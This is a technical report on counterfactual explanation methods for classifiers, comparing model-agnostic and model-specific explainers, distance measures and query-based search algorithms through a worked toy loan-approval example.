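# Model-agnostic and model-specific counterfactual explainers: what each offers in stability and practical use

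## Counterfactual explanations and the programs that produce them

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation might be that they would have got the loan on £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used that example to present the idea to both lawyers and computer scientists. It addressed the dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A model's inner workings are hard to explain because a large neural network contains millions of internal numbers, few applicants could follow a description of them, and companies want to protect their trade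 secrets. Wachter and colleagues proposed describing only the facts on which the decision depended. An applicant can check the recorded income, dispute it or try to raise it without knowing how the model works.

Philosophers such as David Lewis had long analysed statements about what would be true in the "closest possible world" where some fact was different, and Wachter and colleagues adopted the phrase. In machine learning, Guidotti's 2022 survey, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, credits Cui and colleagues (2015) with the first method that treats the search for counterfactuals as an optimisation problem. Cui's group worked on ensembles of decision trees and did not use the word "counterfactual".

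### The model, the counterfactual and the explainer

The model is a classifier, a function b that takes an input x and returns a decision b(x) from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse". The input is a row of feature values, such as an income, a debt and a type of housing. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, call a classifier a black box when the observer does not know its internals or cannot interpret them.

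A counterfactual for x is an input c, close to x, on which the model decides differently, so that b(c) ≠ b(x). Researchers disagree slightly on how close c must be. Guidotti's survey requires the smallest possible difference. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, first define the set of all realistic inputs with a different decision, then pick the nearest. The looser definition suits a comparison of programs because many of them return counterfactuals that change the decision but are not the nearest.

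A toy loan model makes this concrete. The bank looks at an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and computes a score:

z = 0.10·income − 0.20·debt − 2

A bank computes z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2 and approves a loan when z is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 has z = 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the bank refuses. On a chart of income against debt, the points with z = 0 form a straight line, the decision boundary, and the bank approves everyone on the line or on its higher-income side. The shortest route from (30, 10) to the line meets it at a right angle, at an income of 32 and a debt of 6, and has a length of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47. The applicant could also reach the line by changing only one amount, either raising income to 40 or cutting debt to 5.

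An explainer is a program that finds counterfactuals. Guidotti and Ruggieri write it as a function, f_k(x, b, X, A) = C. The function takes the input x, the model b, a set X of known examples and a set A of features that the person can change, and it returns a set C of at most k counterfactuals. C is empty when the program finds none.

Some programs return one of the known examples in X unchanged. If an earlier applicant with income 35 and debt 6 got a loan (z = 0.3), those figures are a counterfactual for the refused applicant. Other programs construct new points and use X only to learn things like the usual range of each feature. The set A narrows the search. If the applicant cannot reduce the debt and A contains only income, the program can no longer return the point (32, 6), and only incomes of 40 or more remain.

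### What makes a counterfactual useful

Wachter and colleagues put two demands at the centre: the decision has to change, and the change to the input has to be small. Later researchers found that these alone often produce impractical advice, as Furman, Łenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) recount in *CEL*, a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods. Six properties now recur in the literature:

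- Validity: the model really does decide differently on c.
- Proximity: c lies at a small distance from x.
- Sparsity: c differs from x in few features.
- Plausibility: c resembles inputs that occur in real data.
- Actionability: c differs from x only in features that belong to A.
- Diversity: when an explainer returns several counterfactuals, they differ from one another.

Researchers measure validity because explainers can return points that don't change the model's decision as intended, and so aren't counterfactuals. For example, a program that searches on a simplified approximation of the model can find a point that produces the desired output from the approximation but not from the real model.

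Plausibility matters because the smallest change that flips a decision can produce an unrealistic input. Searching for that change is nearly the same computation as searching for an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In photographs, the change is often too faint to see. Wachter and colleagues suspected that the altered pictures lie just outside the space of real images, and they warned that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one. Counterfactuals for tables of personal data can also be unrealistic. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) give the example of a new university degree. A degree takes time to earn, so a counterfactual that adds one but leaves the person's age unchanged describes an impossible applicant.

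Whether a counterfactual needs to be actionable depends on who is reading it. Advice to become younger is useless to the applicant, but Guidotti points out that it can expose a bias in the model. An auditor may therefore want an explainer to vary every feature, including those that nobody can change. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have got the loan from the actions that would produce that profile. A counterfactual gives only the profile, even when it respects A. An applicant who takes a distant job to raise income may have to borrow for a car, which also raises their debt. To foresee that, a program needs a causal model of how the features affect one another in the world, which it cannot get from the answers of the bank's model or from its internal structure.

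Guidotti shows why counterfactuals should be diverse by comparing two sets of advice to a refused customer. One lists yearly incomes of $15,000, $15,100 and $14,800. The other contains real alternatives: an income of $15,000, ownership of a car, or repayment of other debts.

These properties conflict even in the toy model. The point (32, 6) is the nearest by straight-line distance but changes both amounts, while setting the debt to 5 changes only one and is slightly farther away, at distance 5. Furman and colleagues found the same conflict when they ran 14 methods on 18 datasets. Wachter's method and a later one, CADEX, produced counterfactuals that were close to the original input but could fall where real data are rare. SACE, which builds counterfactuals from existing cases, produced the ones nearest to the data, but they were much farther from the original input. No method was best on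 every measure.

### How to measure distance

"Close" needs a number, and incomes, debts and housing types do not share a unit. A common solution in benchmarks is a mixed distance:

d(x, c) = (1/m_con) · Σ |x_i − c_i| / MAD_i + (1/m_cat) · Σ [x_i ≠ c_i]

The first sum runs over the m_con numerical features and the second over the m_cat categorical ones. The square bracket equals 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they agree, so the second half of the formula is the share of categorical features that changed. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely a feature varies. It is the median distance of the feature's values from their median.

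Suppose the bank's known examples are five applicants with incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60. The median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 30, and the MAD is 10. If the fifth applicant earned 600 instead of 60, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise sharply. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because it resists extreme values. The applicants' debts are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 30, which gives a MAD of 4. The toy model has no categorical features, so only the first half of the formula applies.

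| Counterfactual | Features changed | Straight-line distance | Mixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 32, debt 6 | 2 | 4.47 | 0.60 |
| Income 30, debt 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.625 |
| Income 40, debt 10 | 1 | 10.00 | 0.50 |

For the same model and applicant, the income of 40 is the farthest of the three by straight-line distance but the nearest by the mixed distance. Incomes vary more than debts among the known examples, so the mixed distance gives less weight to a step in income. A sum of absolute differences also tends to favour changes to few features. With a straight boundary and two numerical features, changing one of the features alone always gives the smallest sum.

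Wachter and colleagues contributed the MAD to this formula. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced DiCE, averaged over the features and scored each categorical feature 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not. They knew this was crude, since getting a new degree takes far more effort than most other categorical changes, but they saw no way to estimate that effort from the data. Guidotti added the numerical and categorical parts together for a benchmark. Furman and colleagues instead combine Euclidean distance for numerical features with a count of categorical mismatches. Guidotti tried several alternatives and got comparable results, which is reassuring when the distance is used only to score finished counterfactuals.

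When a distance guides the search, the choice of distance can determine which explanation the applicant receives. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. For each student, they searched for changes to these inputs that would make the predicted grade average. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average, because its numerical range is much smaller than that of the LSAT score. One student's average went from 3.7 to −1.6, and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With absolute differences divided by the MAD, every grade-point average stayed the same and the LSAT score changed instead. The student with the 2.7 would need an LSAT score of 34.9. For the black students in the sample, the search also changed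 race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

### Two kinds of explainer

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. Let f(c) be the model's score for a candidate c, and let y′ be the score that the applicant wants. The explainer looks for the c that minimises

λ · (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

The first term penalises a candidate whose score misses the target, the second penalises distance from the original input, and λ weights the first against the second. In the loan example, if the target score is 0 and d is squared straight-line distance, the minimum at λ = 20 is an income of 31 and a debt of 8, where z = −0.5 and the bank still refuses the loan. At λ = 180 it moves to 31.8 and 6.4, where z = −0.1. The explainer keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target, and the answer approaches (32, 6). If the score runs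 from 0 to 1 and the target is 1, the first term still penalises a candidate that has already crossed the approval threshold of 0.5, which leads to larger changes than the decision requires. Mothilal and colleagues therefore replaced the first term with a penalty that falls to zero once the score has passed the threshold by a margin.

The formula doesn't specify how to find its minimum. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, which follows the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input feature changes. They started it from several random points, kept the best result, and attributed the speed of the search to modern models having usable gradients. The black box in their title is therefore closed only to the applicant, since the program that computes the explanation uses the model's gradients. Guidotti notes that one can also minimise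 the same formula with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients and only compares the formula's value at a series of trial points.

The two kinds of explainer therefore differ in what the program needs from the model, though both can use the same objective. A model-agnostic explainer needs only queries, in which it sends the model an input and receives an output, so it works with any model that accepts them. A model-specific explainer needs something more, such as gradients or the splits of a decision tree, and works only with models that have it. In the loan example, the gradient is 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt. From these values and the score of −1, a program can calculate the point (32, 6) in one step. A program limited to queries has to find the boundary by sending the model one trial applicant after another.

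### Questions of stability and use

An applicant may need a year to reach an income of 32 and a debt of 6. Verma and colleagues point out that the advice assumes the bank will still use the same model then. Banks retrain and replace their models, so it matters whether a counterfactual remains valid afterwards, which is called robustness to model change.

An explainer that starts from random points may return income 32 and debt 6 on one run and an income of 40 on the next, for the same applicant and the same model. Repeat-run stability is the absence of such variation. Nearby-input stability means that similar applicants receive similar advice, such as one with income 30 and debt 10 and another with income 31 and debt 10. Researchers often use "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably for these properties, although an explainer can have one and lack another.

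Amgoud and Cooper (2026) proved in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no explainer can do all three of the following: always return an explanation, include only values that the person does not already have, and give the same explanation to everyone with the same decision. In the toy model, "Reach an income of 40" works for the applicant with a debt of 10, but it offers nothing new to someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, who also has z = −1.

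An explainer's practical use depends on how long it takes, how many queries it sends to the model, and the share of applicants for whom it finds a valid counterfactual. It also has to work with the model as deployed. An ensemble of decision trees has no useful gradient, and a model that a bank rents from an outside supplier may return only decisions.

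## What it means to use the model only as an oracle

Suppose the bank rents its loan model from an outside supplier. Staff can type in an income and a debt, read the reply ("approve" or "refuse"), and repeat this as often as they like, but they cannot see inside the model. Computer scientists use "oracle" for a device that answers questions of a fixed type without showing how it gets the answers. An explainer has oracle-only access when it can learn about the model only by querying it.

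An explainer that uses the model b only as an oracle starts with the input x, the known examples X, the set A of features that the person can change, and perhaps some random numbers. From these it chooses a first query q₁ and receives the answer b(q₁). It chooses each later query from the same starting material and all the answers so far, until it stops and returns its counterfactuals. These answers are the only information about b that it uses at any step.

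An explainer that uses the model only as an oracle will return identical counterfactuals for any two models that give the same answer to every possible query, provided both runs use the same starting material and random numbers. The explainer chooses its first query before it receives any answer, so that query is the same in both runs. The answers to it are the same, so the second query is too, and so on until the runs end. This holds even if one model is a line of arithmetic and the other is a network with a million weights.

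### Four levels of access

The table uses the toy loan model from the previous section, z = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 2, to show what a program can receive about the refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Each level includes what the levels above it provide.

| Level of access | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| Decision only | "Refuse" |
| Decision with score | The score, −1 |
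| Gradients | The rates of change, 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt |
| Full structure | The formula itself |

A program that sees only decisions gets "refuse" both when it tries an income of 31 and when it tries a debt of 9, so it cannot determine which change helped more. With scores it gets −0.9 and −0.8, which shows that a thousand less debt raises the score twice as much as a thousand more income. A gradient gives the same comparison without the two extra queries, but it describes the model only around one input, and the boundary could bend a little further on. The formula shows that the rates are the same for every applicant, so the boundary is a straight line and (32, 6) is certainly the nearest point on it.

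Oracle-only access covers the first two levels, but some explainers work at only one of them. Some query-only explainers estimate the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at x and at points close to it. If the model returns only decisions, all those points get "refuse", so every difference is zero and the estimate gives no direction to search in. Growing spheres, a method that samples points at random around x until some of them get a different decision, doesn't need scores. Both are model-agnostic, but only growing spheres would work on a rented model that returns just "approve" or "refuse".

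Researchers classify levels of model access differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), Verma and colleagues distinguish access to complete internals, gradients and the prediction function. Their table of 29 methods contains ten that need only predictions, nine that need gradients, eight that need complete internals and two that can use either predictions or gradients. They describe gradient methods as the majority, but the table does not support this. Karimi and colleagues, in their survey, separate "hard" predictions, which are decisions, from "soft" ones, which are scores. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) has two main categories, black-box methods, which only query the model, and white-box methods, some of which need only gradients. In *Explaining Predictions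 from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) defines a model-specific explainer as one that requires full access to the model's inner workings, which leaves no obvious place for a method that needs only gradients.

The four levels rank how much information a program gets, but more information of one kind isn't always more useful. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. An explainer built for trees uses the splits instead of the gradient.

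The phrase "black box" adds to the confusion because it also covers models that are too complex for a person to interpret. A bank may hold every weight of its neural network and still have a black-box model in this sense. An explainer can read the gradients of such a model even though a person cannot interpret it.

### Three questions behind one label

The label "model-agnostic" can describe what an explainer reads from the model, which kinds of model it can handle, or whether it needs training data. Guidotti and Ruggieri use the first sense in their discussion of related work, where a method is model-specific if it requires access to the model's internals. Guidotti uses the second sense in the survey, where an explainer is model-agnostic if it works on any black-box model.

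Freiesleben notes that every method that only queries a model works for any model, since nothing in its procedure refers to how the model is built. But an explainer that handles many types of model may still read their internals. A program could contain separate routines for linear models, trees and neural networks, and so handle almost any model while reading the internals each time. CEML, a software toolbox that Guidotti marks as model-agnostic, gains its breadth in this way, by providing different solutions for different types of model.

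In the notation f_k(x, b, X, A), the known examples X are a separate input from the model b, and an explainer can need a lot of one and little of the other. Guidotti observes that explainers always use some reference data, but the amount varies widely. The distance proposed by Wachter and colleagues needs only the median absolute deviation of each numerical feature. FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, needs the records themselves, which it links into a graph to look for a short path from the applicant to an approved record through regions where data are plentiful.

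FACE doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it is model-agnostic. But an applicant who can only query the bank's model can't run FACE, because it also needs the records of the bank's other customers. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) objects to methods like FACE because access to the entire dataset raises privacy concerns. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that an explainer that returns an existing record may disclose another person's income or school grades.

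At the other extreme, an explainer may use data and ignore the model. Verma and colleagues describe a method by Downs and colleagues that generates counterfactuals from the training data without consulting the trained model. They point out that it is unclear whether the model would give these counterfactuals the desired decision. Querying the model once for each counterfactual would settle that.

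An explainer can use gradients and still have only oracle access to the black-box model. EMAP, for example, queries the model, trains a surrogate neural network to imitate its answers, and then searches with the surrogate's gradients. Freiesleben cautions that a surrogate may not be faithful enough to the original model, which would make the explanation misleading.

### One function, two programs

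Guidotti and Ruggieri define the term more precisely in their formal problem statement. They call an explainer model-agnostic when the definition of f_k does not rely on the internals of b.

Let the first program be the bank's formula. Let the second be a small neural network with two hidden units, which compute

h₁ = max(0, 0.10·income − 0.20·debt − 2)

h₂ = max(0, −0.10·income + 0.20·debt + 2)

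and an output h₁ − h₂. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so the output is −1, the same as the formula's. The two agree for every applicant, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) always equals t. Someone who looked inside would find a line of arithmetic in one case and weights and hidden units in the other, but as functions the two are identical.

The nearest counterfactual is also the same for both programs. Karimi and colleagues' definition, which Freiesleben nearly repeats, refers to the model only through its decisions. Both programs approve the same applicants, and the distance does not depend on the model, so for both, the approved applicant closest to (30, 10) by straight-line distance is (32, 6). A closest one exists because the bank approves applicants who are exactly on the line. If it required z to be above 0, there would always be another approved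 applicant slightly closer to the line.

Freiesleben adds that the nearest counterfactual need not be unique. Suppose the median absolute deviation were 5 instead of 4 for debts and still 10 for income, and the distance were the sum of the two changes, each divided by its deviation. Raising income to 40 would give a distance of 10/10 = 1, and cutting debt to 5 would give 5/5 = 1. Every mixture of the two changes that lies on the boundary would also give 1. The formula and the network would still have the same set of nearest counterfactuals, but two searches could return different members of it.

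Access to the internals therefore cannot change which counterfactuals are nearest, but it can help a program find one faster, as in the one-step calculation of (32, 6) from the gradient.

A program that can only query the model may also be unable to prove that a counterfactual is the nearest. Suppose the supplier has added an odd rule that approves anyone with an income of exactly £30,417 and a debt of exactly £10,000. Unless the program tries that exact pair, it gets the same answers as before and returns (32, 6), although a counterfactual now lies £417 away. To rule out such a rule, it would have to try all of the roughly 63 million pairs of whole-pound amounts closer to the applicant than (32, 6). Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries. If the program knew that the score was linear, three well-chosen queries would give it the three coefficients.

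Access to the model's structure makes it possible to prove that no counterfactual exists within a given distance, without trying every applicant. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called MACE that does this. It translates the model into a logical formula that is true of an input and a decision exactly when the model gives that input that decision. Each path from root to leaf in a decision tree becomes a clause, as does each arithmetic step in a neural network. MACE adds the condition that the counterfactual lies within some distance δ and passes the result to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist.

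For the loan applicant, let the distance be the larger of the two changes, in thousands. (MACE also divides each change by the feature's range, which this example leaves out.)

- At δ = 4 the solver finds an approved applicant.
- At δ = 2 it finds none, because even an income of 32 and a debt of 8 give z = −0.4.
- At δ = 3 it again finds none, since the best score is −0.1.
- At δ = 3.5 it finds one, with a best score of 0.05.

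The nearest counterfactual is thus at most 3.5 away, and the solver has proved that none lies within 3. Each further question halves the interval containing the true distance, 3.33.

MACE would produce different logical formulas for the network and the bank's line of arithmetic, but the same applicants would satisfy both. The solver would therefore reach the same result at each distance. It might return a slightly different applicant, because a solver may return any values that meet the conditions.

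### When the internals do change the answer

Real explainers often return something other than the exact nearest counterfactual, and their output then depends on how they search. An oracle-only explainer is guaranteed to return the same output for the formula and the network, because its queries return identical results from both. Gradient methods come close to this guarantee, with two qualifications, because a gradient also depends on the score function, not on the program that computes it.

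Standard software can compute different gradients for the network and the formula, although they are the same function. At z = 0, both hidden units are exactly at the point where max(0, t) bends, and the software sets the slope there to 0. It would therefore compute a gradient of 0 for the network, but of 0.10 and −0.20 for the formula.

The other concerns what counts as "the same function". A model with the score 10z makes the same decisions as the bank's model, but its scores and gradients are ten times larger. With Wachter's objective, a target score of 0 and λ = 20, the search on the bank's model ends, as before, at an income of 31 and a debt of 8. On the rescaled model, the same settings give about 31.98 and 6.04. Raising λ moves both results towards (32, 6), so the difference shrinks if the search continues for long enough. An explainer that uses only decisions would treat the two models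 identically.

Approximating the model departs further from oracle use. FOCUS, a method by Lučić and colleagues for ensembles of decision trees, replaces the sharp split at each node with a smooth curve so that a search can follow gradients. The smoothed version depends on the structure of the trees as well as their outputs.

Consider a tree that approves a loan if income is at least 32 and debt is at most 8. A second tree asks about income, then debt, then income again. The repeated question changes no decision, so the trees are identical as functions. Now replace each question with the standard S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and multiply the results along the path to approval. The smoothed scores are

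σ(income − 32) · σ(8 − debt) for the first tree

σ(income − 32)² · σ(8 − debt) for the second

At an income of 30 and a debt of 10, the first tree's score rises as fast with a small increase in income as with an equal cut in debt. The second tree's score rises twice as fast with income. A search that followed these slopes in very small steps, without a penalty for distance, would reach a debt of 8 for both trees, but an income of 32 for the first and about 33 for the second. Both changes would secure the loan, but an applicant scored by the second tree would be told to earn an extra £1,000 because that tree contains a redundant question. A distance penalty would reduce the gap but might not remove it.

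Guidotti classes FOCUS as specific to tree ensembles but calls it "theoretically model-agnostic". The second label is reasonable if it means that someone could build smooth approximations of other models. But FOCUS is not model-agnostic by Guidotti and Ruggieri's definition, because its output can depend on model internals that don't affect any decision.

The definition of "model-agnostic" can be read in two ways. It can require that the explainer's procedure not use the model's internals, which amounts to oracle-only access, or only that its result not depend on them. Every oracle-only explainer meets both requirements. A program that read the model's full structure, found the exact nearest counterfactual and broke ties by a fixed rule would meet only the second. In this report, "model-agnostic" means oracle-only access, because that determines where a program can run.

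Lučić objects that interpreting a model's predictions while treating it as a black box is "somewhat contradictory", since it is hard to understand what a model is doing without access to its internal processes. She adds that the people who produce explanations often have full access, though auditors may not. Freiesleben agrees that full access is more realistic for explainers. The objection is strong for anyone who wants to know how a model reaches its scores. But a counterfactual shows only which inputs would get a different decision, and for that purpose the formula and the network are interchangeable. Even so, someone who has access to the model's structure and ignores it gives up speed and the possibility of proof.

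### Three disputed labels

**MACE** has "model-agnostic" in its name, and Guidotti classifies it that way, while Verma and colleagues place it among the solver-based methods that need complete access to the model's internals. Both labels are right, because the first describes the range of models MACE handles and the second describes the access it needs. Karimi and colleagues were contrasting MACE with earlier methods that handled only decision trees, only linear models or only differentiable ones. MACE works on logistic regression, neural networks, decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees that vote. Verma and colleagues list the kinds of model it handles as "linear", which is too narrow because it also covers trees. But MACE requires the model as a program in a simple language with assignments, conditions and loops of limited length. The bank that rents its model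 can't supply such a program, so it can't use MACE. In the terms used here, MACE is a model-specific explainer with unusually wide scope.

The ALIBI software library includes the explainers CEM and CEGP and a version of Wachter's method. Guidotti and Ruggieri describe all three as designed to explain deep neural networks, and Guidotti's survey lists them as methods for differentiable models. But in the same survey, Guidotti ran them on random forests, which worked because the code uses only the function that returns the model's predicted probabilities. In their table, Verma and colleagues list CEGP as needing "black-box or gradient" access but applying only to "differentiable" models. If black-box access is enough for CEGP, its restriction to differentiable models cannot come from the access it needs.

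A published method and its code can therefore deserve different labels, and the code's label matters more to someone deciding what to install. The advice to use the method only with differentiable models may still be sound, because a random forest's score changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds. If a small trial step crosses none, the score stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. The search may then make no progress, even though the program reports no error.

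Mothilal and colleagues introduced DiCE as a gradient method, and Guidotti and Ruggieri say it is not model-agnostic because it handles only differentiable models. The software later gained modes that work by querying the model. Yuan and colleagues ran three of them on classifiers built with XGBoost, a library that trains ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. One mode samples changes at random. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best. The third searches the training data with a k-d tree, a structure for finding nearby records quickly, and returns only records that already exist there, so it needs the training data as well as query access. Whether DiCE is model-agnostic therefore depends on the mode.

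The table below therefore describes each method in the form someone would run. "Any" in the third column means any model that returns the kind of answer listed in the second.

| Method | What it reads from the model | Models it can handle | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres | Decisions | Any | None for the search itself |
| Nearest existing record with a different decision | Decisions | Any | Records to choose from |
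| Surrogate decision tree | Decisions | Any | Records to train the surrogate |
| FACE | Decisions with scores | Any | The full set of records |
| Wachter's objective with Nelder–Mead | Scores | Any | The spread of each numerical feature |
| ALIBI's CEM and CEGP, given only a prediction function | Scores | Any, though designed for neural networks | Records to train an autoencoder, a network that learns what realistic inputs look like |
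| DiCE, random mode | Predictions | Any | The range of each feature |
| DiCE, k-d tree mode | Predictions | Any | The training records |
| Wachter's objective with Adam | Scores and gradients | Differentiable | The spread of each numerical feature |
| DiCE, original mode | Scores and gradients | Differentiable | The spread of each numerical feature |
| FOCUS | Full structure | Tree ensembles | None, unless the chosen distance uses it |
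| MACE | Full structure, as a program | Any model that its programming language can express | The range of each feature |

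## How explainers search using queries alone

An explainer that can only query the model must first find an input on which the model decides differently, then look for one closer to x. Some of the main search methods draw trial inputs at random around x, while others build them from real records or earlier trials.

### Growing spheres

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced growing spheres, a method for people who know nothing about the classifier or its training data, such as a physician using a diagnostic tool. The method draws n random points in a ball of radius η around x. If the classifier assigns any of them a different class from x, the ball may extend past the nearest boundary, so the method halves η and draws again until all n points get the same class as x. It then searches outwards, drawing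 n points at distances between η and 2η, then between 2η and 3η, and so on, until a layer contains a point with a different class. If that layer contains several such points, the method keeps the one nearest to x.

In the loan example, let η be 8 and n be 100, with amounts in thousands. One query shows that the bank refuses the applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. The approval line is 4.47 away, so the first ball, of radius 8, crosses it, and the bank approves about 10 of the 100 points. The program halves η to 4, which is too small to reach the line, so the next 100 queries all return "refuse". The program then draws 100 points at distances between 4 and 8, and the bank approves about 20 of them. Suppose the nearest approved point is 4.84 away, with an income of 32.4 and a debt of 5.8.

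In a second stage, the program tries to simplify this result. It resets the feature that changed least to its original value, queries the model again, and repeats until the decision reverts. Here income changed least, but the bank refuses an income of 30 with a debt of 5.8 (z = −0.16), so both changes stay. The run used 1 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 302 queries.

With these settings, about half of all runs find a point within 0.34, or £340, of the shortest possible distance. Smaller layers give a better answer but take many more queries. Laugel and colleagues used η = 0.001 and n = 10,000 for a model of news articles with 58 features. If the program first divides income and debt by 100, so that both run from 0 to 1, their settings take 45 rounds of sampling, or 450,000 queries, to reach the line. The answer is then almost certainly within £28 of the shortest distance.

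The published pseudocode, read literally, skips the layer from η to 2η, although the accompanying text includes it. In the loan example, a literal implementation would search the ball of radius 4 and then the layer between 8 and 12, so it would find no counterfactual nearer than 8.

Random directions also work less well as the number of features grows. If the bank records 98 more features, on the same scale, that its model ignores, a random step spreads over 100 features, and typically only about a tenth of its length points towards the line. Even the best of 10,000 random points would have to be about 12 away to cross it. The second stage can undo the useless changes using one query each, but it resets features in order of size, starting with the smallest change. It stops when it resets the income change and the bank refuses, so any larger useless changes remain in the advice.

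### Starting from real records

Someone who has records of earlier applicants can choose better starting points. Guidotti and Ruggieri describe two methods that use such records in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*. The first is a brute-force search over binned values. It takes the known examples that received a different decision than x did, divides each feature's range into r equal bins, and uses the middle of each bin as a trial value. It substitutes these values into x, changing at most n features at a time, and ranks the resulting candidates by their distance from x.

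Suppose the approved applicants have incomes between 30 and 60 and debts between 0 and 12. Dividing each range into three bins gives trial incomes of 35, 45 and 55 and trial debts of 2, 6 and 10. The nearest candidate keeps the applicant's income of 30 and changes the debt to 6, and the bank refuses it. The next raises the income to 35 and keeps the original debt, and the bank refuses that too. The third has an income of 35 and a debt of 6, and the bank approves it.

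The program then refines this candidate by bisection, which in its simplest version starts by testing the point halfway between x and the candidate. The bank refuses an income of 32.5 with a debt of 8, so the boundary must lie between that point and the candidate. It also refuses the point three-quarters of the way from x to the candidate, then approves the point seven-eighths of the way. Each query halves the remaining interval, and after ten of them the program has an income of about 33.85 and a debt of about 6.92, at a distance of 4.93 from x. The whole search has taken 14 queries. Bisection always ends at a point where the decision changes, but it searches only along one line, and the nearest point on the boundary, (32, 6), is not on that line.

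Brute force takes few queries here because there are only two features. FICO, a credit dataset in the same paper, has 22 features that an applicant can change. With ten bins, changing one or two of them gives up to 23,320 candidates, and allowing three adds 1.54 million. Guidotti and Ruggieri state a complexity that grows with n·r for each subset of features, which fits a program that replaces one value at a time, but trying every combination means testing rⁿ candidates. The program also needs one query per record to find which records the model decides differently, unless the bank has stored the decisions.

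*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) uses a single record, the nearest training example that the model classifies correctly and decides differently from x. It copies that example's values into x one feature at a time until the decision changes. In each round it tries every value it has not yet copied and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the other decision.

If the nearest approved applicant has an income of 34 and a debt of 4, the program first tries copying each value alone. Copying the income gives a score of −0.6, and copying the debt gives 0.2, which is an approval. The program returns an income of 30 and a debt of 4 after two queries. A debt of 5 would have been enough, but NICE doesn't refine the values it copies. If the nearest approved applicant instead had an income of 35 and a debt of 6, neither value alone would be enough, and the program would return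 both values after three queries.

Because the last possible combination is the record itself, NICE always finds a counterfactual if the training data contain a suitable record. At worst it needs m queries in the first round, m − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of m(m + 1)/2. For Adult, a 12-feature dataset of US census records often used to train income classifiers, that is 78 queries. Two variants rank the copies differently. One divides the gain in score by the added distance, and the other favours copies that make the result look more like the training data.

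Guidotti and Ruggieri's second method trains a surrogate decision tree on the model's predictions for the known examples. Each leaf that predicts a different decision from the one x received has a list of conditions, such as "income at least 31 and debt at most 6". The program starts with the leaves whose conditions x comes closest to meeting. For each leaf, it takes the nearest real record that reaches it, resets any feature the person cannot change to its value in x, and queries the real model to check the result.

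The last query matters because a tree cuts the chart only horizontally and vertically, while the bank's boundary slopes. An applicant who meets the requirements of the leaf above with an income of 31 and a debt of 6 has z = −0.1, so the bank refuses them again.

LORE, an earlier explainer, fits a decision tree to artificial inputs near x and returns the tree's rules. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) applied these rules directly on five datasets with five kinds of classifier, and between about 10% and 26% of the resulting counterfactuals got the intended decision. They attributed the low rate to a poor approximation of the model's boundary. They had cut LORE's search to a tenth of its usual size to save time, but they report that this did not significantly affect its performance.

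### Genetic search

CoGS, from Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, uses a genetic search. It starts with 1,000 candidates whose feature values are random, except that each value has a small chance of being the original one from x. In each of 100 generations, it makes new candidates through crossover, which swaps feature values between two candidates, and mutation, which changes a few values at random and moves a numerical feature by at most an eighth of its range. It then repeatedly draws two candidates and keeps the better one until it has the next generation.

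"Better" means a lower value of

½ · (scaled distance from x) + ½ · (share of features changed) + (1 if the decision is wrong, otherwise 0)

The first two terms add up to at most 1, so a candidate with the wrong decision never beats one with the right decision, however close it is to x. The formula uses only decisions, so CoGS works without scores. However, it needs many queries, something like 100,000 per explanation for 1,000 candidates over 100 generations.

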